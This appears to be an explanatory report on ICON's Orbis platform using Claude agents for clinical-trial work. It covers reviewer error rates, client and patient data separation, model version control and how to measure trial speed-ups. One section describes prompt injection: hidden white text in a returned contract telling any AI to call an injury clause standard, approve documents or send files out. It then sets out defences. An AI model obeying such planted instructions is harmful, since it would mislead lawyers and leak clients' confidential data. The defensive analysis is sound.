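ICON says on its Orbis page that its experts "review, validate, and finalise every output" and that people still make the decisions. Clients should want this policy for safety reports and contracts. ICON does not say how long the experts spend reviewing, what they compare the drafts with or how often they find a mistake.

The phrase also can't mean quite the same thing for every agent. A lawyer can finalise a contract, but someone who asks an agent about ICON's procedures often doesn't know the answer and can check it only by opening the source the agent cites. Some of the worst mistakes leave experts nothing to review, such as when ICON's planned early-warning tool fails to raise an alert. To find such failures, ICON would have to check a sample of cases in which the software found nothing.

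"Validate" is the strongest word in the sentence, but carefully reading one draft doesn't validate the system that wrote it. ICON may well also validate its agents formally, since its clients have to ask about validation, but it has not published any results.

Careful review also takes a lot of time. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check each of the 60 country templates that ICON's contract agent can prepare, the full set takes 20 hours. That may still be much faster than the old method, but the lawyer will be under pressure to speed up, especially if the first 30 templates had no errors.

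### How many errors reviewers miss

A company's sign-off isn't always enough to catch AI errors. When inspectors from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, find a problem, the company has to reply with an explanation and a plan. The inspectors have received AI-assisted replies with "references to MHRA guidance that doesn't exist", according to EMWA's *News Summary* (2026), a bulletin for medical writers. The companies either didn't check the references or missed the invented ones.

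The best experimental evidence is the study by Parikh and colleagues, in which an AI tool made staff more accurate at reviewing cancer patients' charts, although they accepted some of its mistakes. AI can therefore improve accuracy on average and still introduce errors that a person working alone would not have made. But the tool in that study was often wrong, which gave staff a reason to stay alert. A tool that is nearly always right is harder to supervise, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

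Suppose Claude drafts 1,000 documents and 2% of them contain a serious error. Reviewers who catch 80% of those 20 documents will find 16 and miss four. Because only one document in 50 has a serious error, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

| Documents with a serious error, out of 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
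| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 3 |

The last row shows what could happen when a model improves. The new model makes a quarter as many serious errors, so the number left after review would fall from four to one if reviewers kept catching the same share. If they start to trust the model and catch only 40%, three are left.

Four errors hardly matter in meeting summaries, but in safety reports each one could delay a warning. The fair comparison is with the old process. If staff writing by hand would have left six serious errors in the same documents, the AI-assisted process is safer, and insisting on perfection would make patients worse off.

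The 2% is only an illustration. Published tests on trial documents don't give a reliable error rate for today's Claude. Shin and colleagues found a 5% error rate, but they tested a much older model on extracting basic facts from protocols, such as the country, where a mistake does less harm than a mistake in a dose. Neither ICON nor Anthropic has published an error rate for Claude on ICON's own documents.

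ICON could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding deliberate mistakes to some drafts, such as a wrong dose or a missing symptom, and removing those mistakes before the documents go out. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. ICON would learn much less from an ordinary audit. If four errors remained in 1,000 documents, a check of 100 documents would find none of them about two times in three.

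A second reviewer who also caught 80% would reduce the four remaining errors to about one, if the two worked independently. But a second reviewer who sees the first one's signature may relax, and some errors are hard for anyone to see. It may be better to give the second reviewer a different job. One person could check the draft against the patient's records, while the other uses the records to list the facts the report must contain, then looks for them in the draft. The second method is slower but better at finding omissions.

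### Keeping clients and patients' data apart

The FDA tells companies to consider cybersecurity, but its draft guidance doesn't cover it. A model could therefore pass all seven steps in the guidance and still expose a client's confidential information.

ICON works for drug makers that compete with one another, and some of its tools are useful because they learn from earlier work. For example, a contract agent might find the last agreement ICON signed with a hospital for drug maker A and use it to draft one for drug maker B. The draft could carry over what A paid for each scan or, worse, the name of A's unannounced drug. The safeguard is to check permissions before the search, as with clients' queries from within Claude. ICON can also keep a separate library of approved wording with names and prices removed.

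In its July release, ICON called Orbis a "secure, governed" platform and promised clients secure access to its insights, but didn't explain how it separates one client's material from another's. Clients may also worry that Anthropic will train future models on their plans. Anthropic's standard terms for business customers prohibited this as of 2025, but ICON's contract with Anthropic isn't public and may differ.

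Patient data can also end up somewhere the law or the consent form doesn't allow. Trial databases normally identify patients by number, but the free text that Claude is good at reading often contains more identifying details, such as a doctor's letter with a patient's name, village and rare disease. ICON can remove those details before the text reaches the model, process European records in Europe, and log every request so it can later show where the data went.

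Where patients' records are stored could become more important. In early July 2026, Sweden's privacy authority warned that a US Supreme Court decision might affect transfers of personal data to the United States, EMWA reports. It advised changing nothing yet but preparing for the possible loss of the EU decision that permits many of these transfers. A company that already keeps European patients' records in Europe would have less to change.

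ICON has not disclosed whether an Orbis agent's requests to Claude go through Microsoft or straight to Anthropic, or in which countries the data is handled. ICON builds its agents with Microsoft's Azure cloud and Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, according to the June release that City AM carried. Before a trial starts, a client should probably ask for a diagram of the route its patients' data takes.

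### Hidden instructions

An agent that reads outside documents can mistake text in them for instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose a hospital returns a contract containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to describe the injury clause as standard. A lawyer wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it and might leave the clause out of its list of changes. Someone could also hide instructions to mark a document as approved or send a file to an outside address.

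No model resists every such attack, so limiting what the agent can do is more dependable protection. An agent that reads outside contracts shouldn't also be able to send email or search other clients' files. Software can strip out hidden text, and a person should approve any step that is hard to undo. For contracts, an ordinary comparison program can list every changed word without using a language model. That would expose the altered clause regardless of what the agent reported.

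Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection and has published results, but these can't show how well a particular ICON agent, with its own tools and permissions, would resist it. ICON has not published any such tests of its agents. It says Orbis agents carry out routine steps such as filing "under human direction" and "with full oversight". How much that would help depends on whether a person approves each step beforehand or checks a log afterwards.

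### When the model changes

A new version of Claude may be better overall but worse at the one task ICON has validated. Suppose ICON tests its safety-report agent on 500 past cases, and the old version gets 475 right and the new version 480. The new version could have corrected 15 old mistakes and made ten new ones. If it left out a death in all ten, ICON should keep the old version.

The safeguard is to keep each validated agent on a fixed model version, rerun the tests before any change, and read the cases where the old and new versions give different answers. Changes to the agent's instructions or the documents it searches need the same checks because they can alter its answers as much as a new model can. The FDA recommends monitoring a model throughout its use and repeating parts of the assessment after a change, with more effort where the risk is higher.

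Anthropic helps with this by offering fixed versions of its models. It also retires old versions, and as of 2025 it promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Many trials last for years, so ICON may have to validate a new version mid-trial. If Claude is helping to identify heart attacks, a change halfway through could make later patients look healthier or sicker than earlier ones. ICON could run both versions on the same letters for a while, or have the new version reread the old letters so that one version covers the whole trial. It has not published a policy on model changes in Orbis, and a sponsor would be wise to require notice of them in its contract.

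## How to tell whether trials get shorter

Companies routinely measure enrolment timelines, amendments and start-up times, and The Next Web's report on the deal said that if Claude shortens any of them, "the numbers will show it". But ICON's averages could improve for other reasons, and they might not change visibly if Claude helps only some trials.

### Why averages can mislead

A CRO's average trial length can fall because its mix of trials changes, even if no trial gets faster. According to Tufts figures in Miessler (2024), *Sponsors Face Fewer Financial Hits for Drug Delays Today, New Data Show*, the average phase III trial takes 1,328 days from protocol approval to closeout, compared with 1,028 for phase II and 641 for phase I. If a CRO goes from 60% phase III and 40% phase II trials one year to the reverse the next, its average falls by 60 days, or 5%.

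ICON's mix of work seems to be changing. Edgeman reports that ICON was covering 30% more biotech companies in October than a year earlier. Biotech companies often run smaller and earlier-phase trials than large drug makers do.

Poor performers also tend to improve by chance. In the earlier example of 60 ordinary hospitals, 15 have no patients after four months. If ICON gave those 15 a new tool, they would enrol about 15 patients between them in the next four months even if the tool did nothing. A hospital that enrolled eight patients in the first four months would, on average, enrol only five in the next four. A manager who didn't know this might conclude that the tool works and that successful hospitals become complacent.

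The first results will probably look too good as well. An average phase III trial whose protocol was approved on the day of the Anthropic announcement would close in March 2030, so a count of finished trials at the end of 2028 will include only the fast ones. The remedy is to include unfinished trials and compare them with older trials at the same age, for example by the share of patients enrolled after 12 months.

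### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what ICON hopes to improve. Some of the data is public on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry.

| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol approval to first patient | Start-up | The registry gives the trial's start date, but only ICON and the sponsor have the approval date |
| First to last patient enrolled | Enrolment speed | The registry gives the start, and outsiders can estimate the end from the date the trial stops being listed as recruiting |
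| Actual time against the original plan | Forecasting as well as speed | The registry keeps the sponsor's first completion date, but the enrolment deadline is in private plans |
| Amendments per protocol | Drafting, safety findings and changes of strategy | ICON and the sponsor; the public often sees the protocol only when the results come out |
| Share of sites enrolling nobody | Site selection | ICON and the sponsor |

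A trial's main page shows only the latest completion date, so a reader has to open the version history to find earlier ones. Data Lookout gives the example of a leukaemia trial by Loxo Oncology, part of Eli Lilly, whose completion date moved from June 2025 to October 2027. This change doesn't prove that enrolment was slow, because the completion date also depends on how long doctors follow the patients.

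The registry is often out of date, too. Sponsors must report a change in recruitment status within 30 days, but most other details need updating only once a year. Among trials listed as recruiting, half had gone more than 192 days without an edit. Entries also often omit the CRO, so outsiders can't reliably identify ICON's trials, let alone the ones in which staff used Claude.

Any of these measures can mislead if ICON reports it alone. The first patient may join at one quick hospital while 119 others are still negotiating contracts, so ICON should also report when half the hospitals were open for enrollment.

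The share of sites that enrol nobody varies by region. In Getz's 2012 data, it was 7% in Western Europe and 20% in Latin America. But the Latin American sites reached 104% of their enrolment targets, while the Western European sites reached 69%. If those percentages leave out the sites that enrolled nobody, including them lowers the figures to about 83% for Latin America and 64% for Western Europe. A CRO that moved a trial from Latin America to Western Europe could therefore report far fewer sites that enrolled nobody and still fall further behind its targets.

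### The critical path

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. Saving time on a step outside that chain doesn't make the project finish sooner.

Suppose a hospital's site contract takes 100 days and ICON cuts that to 90, the size of improvement it reported in October. The hospital also needs ethics approval, which runs alongside the contract. If approval takes 80 days, the hospital opens the trial ten days sooner. If approval takes 95, it opens the trial five days sooner, and if approval takes 120, the faster contract makes no difference.

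Ten days is about 2% of a 15-month enrolment period, and enrolment would finish ten days sooner only if every hospital opened ten days earlier. If a third of the hospitals were waiting for their contracts and the rest for something else, enrolment would finish about three days sooner.

Enrolling more patients per hospital would have a much larger effect. Suppose a trial enrols 360 patients in 15 months, or 24 a month, and a third of them come from one group of hospitals. If that group doubles its enrolment from eight patients a month to 16, the total rises to 32 a month. The trial then fills in 11.25 months, a quarter less time, even though the other hospitals enrol patients at the same rate as before.

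An average phase III trial takes 1,328 days. The saving of nearly four months is about 9% of that, and ten days is less than 1%.

Faster programming, like faster contracting, may not shorten a trial. Programmers can convert much of the data while patients are still in follow-up, so the 28% saving that ICON reported shortens a trial only if the final analysis would otherwise have waited for the programmers. It may still save ICON money.

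### How many trials a test would need

Suppose ICON chose at random which trials to run with Claude and compared how long the two groups took. Statisticians would usually compare the logarithms of the durations, so that a few very long trials don't dominate the result and a 10% cut counts equally in a short trial and a long one.

If the natural logarithm of duration has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the median trial takes 18 months, about two-thirds of trials take between 11 and 30 months. With that spread, each group needs about 15.7 × 0.5² ÷ (ln r)² trials for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual statistical standard. Here r is the new duration divided by the old one, so it is 0.9 for a 10% cut.

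| Real cut in duration | Trials needed per group | Trials needed per group if known differences explain half the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 9,600 | About 4,800 |
| 10% | About 350 | About 180 |
| 25% | About 48 | About 24 |

The last column assumes that the analysis adjusts for differences such as phase, disease and planned number of patients. Even with that adjustment, demonstrating a 10% cut would take about 350 trials in total. Ten drug companies and two CROs together supplied 151 for the 2012 Tufts study.

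A 10% improvement would be valuable, but ICON could easily fail to detect it. If ICON compared 50 trials with 50 others and found no clear difference, that would be weak evidence that Claude had no effect.

A 2% saving in the length of whole trials would be too small to detect, so ICON should test a contract tool by measuring how long contracts take. If contract times vary as much in percentage terms as trial durations do, about 350 contracts per group would be enough to show a 10% cut. Six trials with 120 hospitals each would supply both groups. ICON would need somewhat more in practice, because contracts for the same trial resemble one another.

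### Ways to run the comparison

The simplest design compares results before and after a tool is introduced. It needs no planning, and ICON's October figures appear to come from such a comparison. But in 2026 ICON was also rolling out Microsoft's software, extending its older agents and taking on new clients. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, so ICON could credit their combined effect to whichever tool it was discussing.

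A staggered rollout is better and costs little more, since ICON can't give everyone a tool on the same day anyway. It could draw lots to decide which countries get Claude's contract drafting in January, April, July and October. If the time to agree a contract falls from 100 days to 85 in countries that have the tool, and from 100 to 92 in those still waiting, the fair estimate of the tool's effect is seven days, because the other eight would probably have been saved anyway. ICON has to stick to the order it drew, because if managers let the keenest countries go first, the comparison will partly measure those countries' enthusiasm.

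ICON could test tools that help individual hospitals by randomly choosing which hospitals in a trial get them. The hospitals would share a protocol, a drug and a sponsor, which removes much of the variation between trials. For example, half the hospitals could get screening questions that Claude had prepared from the protocol, while the other half worked as usual.

Suppose enrolment follows the earlier Poisson–gamma example, averaging 0.5 patients per hospital per month, and ICON counts patients for 12 months. A trial with 60 hospitals in each group could reliably detect an increase in enrolment of about 50%. To detect a 25% increase, ICON would need about 205 hospitals per group, which four average phase III trials could supply. A 25% increase in enrolment shortens the enrolment period by 20%. Detecting this by comparing whole trials would take about 79 trials per group.

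This design has weaknesses too. A CRA who visits hospitals in both groups may pass on what they learned from the tool to the hospitals without it, which makes the difference look smaller. ICON's staff may also give more attention to the hospitals with the tool, which makes the difference look larger.

Random assignment of hospitals can't test protocol writing, because every hospital in a trial follows the same protocol. ICON would instead have to choose at random which draft protocols Claude reviews, then compare the number of avoidable amendments with and without its review. To test site selection, planners could choose half of a trial's hospitals from the list produced with Claude and half from the old one, then compare enrolment without telling the CRAs which list each hospital came from.

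Whichever design ICON chooses, it should write down the main measure and the length of the test before starting, because with five measures and dozens of countries, at least one measure will improve somewhere by chance.

### What the Cochrane review found

Researchers have been running small randomised tests inside real trials for decades, to find out which recruitment methods work. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its summary of them on 15 September 2026. Parker, Mongelli and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, found 91 such studies involving at least 176,747 people. The studies tested 65 methods, and only five had high-certainty evidence:

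| Method | Change in the share of people who joined |
|---|---|
| Telling patients which treatment they get, instead of using a blinded placebo | Up 10 percentage points |
| Phoning people who didn't answer a posted invitation | Up 6 points |
| Sending a letter or leaflet in advance to encourage people to join | Little or no difference |
| Adding multimedia information through a link or QR code | Little or no difference |
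| Redesigning the information leaflet and testing it on users | Little or no difference |

The biggest gain in recruitment is of limited use to ICON's clients. Many drug trials don't let patients or doctors know who is on the drug because knowing can bias the results, and few sponsors would give up that protection to recruit faster.

Phone calls are more practical. *Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises researchers on when to repeat such tests, gives results from the two studies. In one, for people on long-term sick leave, 12% joined after a call and 4.5% joined without one. In the other, a trial of bowel cancer screening, 12% joined after a call and 7% without one. Both had low recruitment to begin with, so a call may add less where many people already agree to join.

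Across six studies and 27,805 people, carefully tested leaflets made almost no difference to enrolment. This is a reason to doubt that AI will raise enrolment by writing clearer information for patients. Clear information is still worth providing, because people should understand what they are agreeing to.

Very few studies tested anything like ICON's tools. Only ten looked at methods aimed at the people or sites doing the recruiting. One tested software that flagged eligible patients during family doctors' appointments in five European countries, but reported recruitment for only two. Parker and colleagues judged the study to be at high risk of bias and left out its results. Their search also ended in February 2023, two years before the heart failure trial of AI prescreening came out.

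In a small British study, family practices collected trial data either on paper or through an internet system. Recruitment was 13 percentage points lower with the internet system. The study had only 80 participants, so the finding is uncertain, but new software can make extra work for the people who use it.

Researchers in this field have been slow to repeat their tests. An earlier version of the review covered 45 trials, and its reviewers complained that researchers kept inventing methods instead of retesting old ones, according to *Interventions to improve recruitment and retention in clinical trials*. In the new version, 49 of the 65 methods still have only one study behind them. Opt-out consent, which means contacting people unless they opt out, was one of the earlier successes but now looks less secure. The update's only evidence for it is a study of 152 people, which Parker and colleagues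 rate as low certainty.

The review measures how many people join, not how quickly a trial fills. A hospital with many eligible patients but only one nurse to phone them might recruit faster by adding a second nurse than by using any of the 65 methods.

### What a day's delay costs

For about thirty years, people selling faster trials have claimed that each day of delay costs a drug maker $4 million or more in lost sales. Getz (2024), in *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial Really Cost?*, traces the number to two 1993 estimates, one by a US congressional office and one by the Boston Consulting Group. Both divided the expected annual sales of a typical blockbuster drug by 365. Most drugs aren't blockbusters, so the result was never a good guide to an ordinary trial.

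Tufts replaced it with the average daily sales of 645 drugs launched since 2000. In June 2024, Getz put the value of a day at about $500,000 and said it was falling by $80,000 to $100,000 a year. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) gives about $800,000 from the same number of drugs and doesn't explain the change. The $500,000 may be a median and the $800,000 a mean. Miessler reports median daily sales of $680,000 for rare-disease drugs and $420,000 for other drugs, so the median for all drugs should lie between those two. A few drugs with very high sales could easily pull the mean up to $800,000.

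The lower figure is still in use, for example in an August commentary in Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Larger figures are also still in use. An executive at a legal services company put the losses at up to $8 million a day in an opinion piece that ran in the same issue of CenterWatch's newsletter as Miessler's report.

Tufts also estimated the direct cost of running a trial at about $40,000 a day across phases II and III, and $55,716 in phase III alone. These figures leave out the sponsor's own staff and overheads. They are total budgets divided by trial length, so a sponsor that finishes a day early won't save the full amount, because it still has to pay for the same patients, scans and blood tests.

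At $500,000 a day, the nearly four months saved in the enrolment example would be worth about $57 million in sales. But more than half of phase III programmes fail, and a failed drug has no sales to bring forward. If the drug has a 46% chance of success, the expected gain is about $26 million at the lower Tufts figure and $42 million at the higher one. The old figure of $4 million a day, with no allowance for failure, would give more than $450 million. These amounts are sales, not profit, and exclude the benefit to patients of getting a useful medicine sooner.
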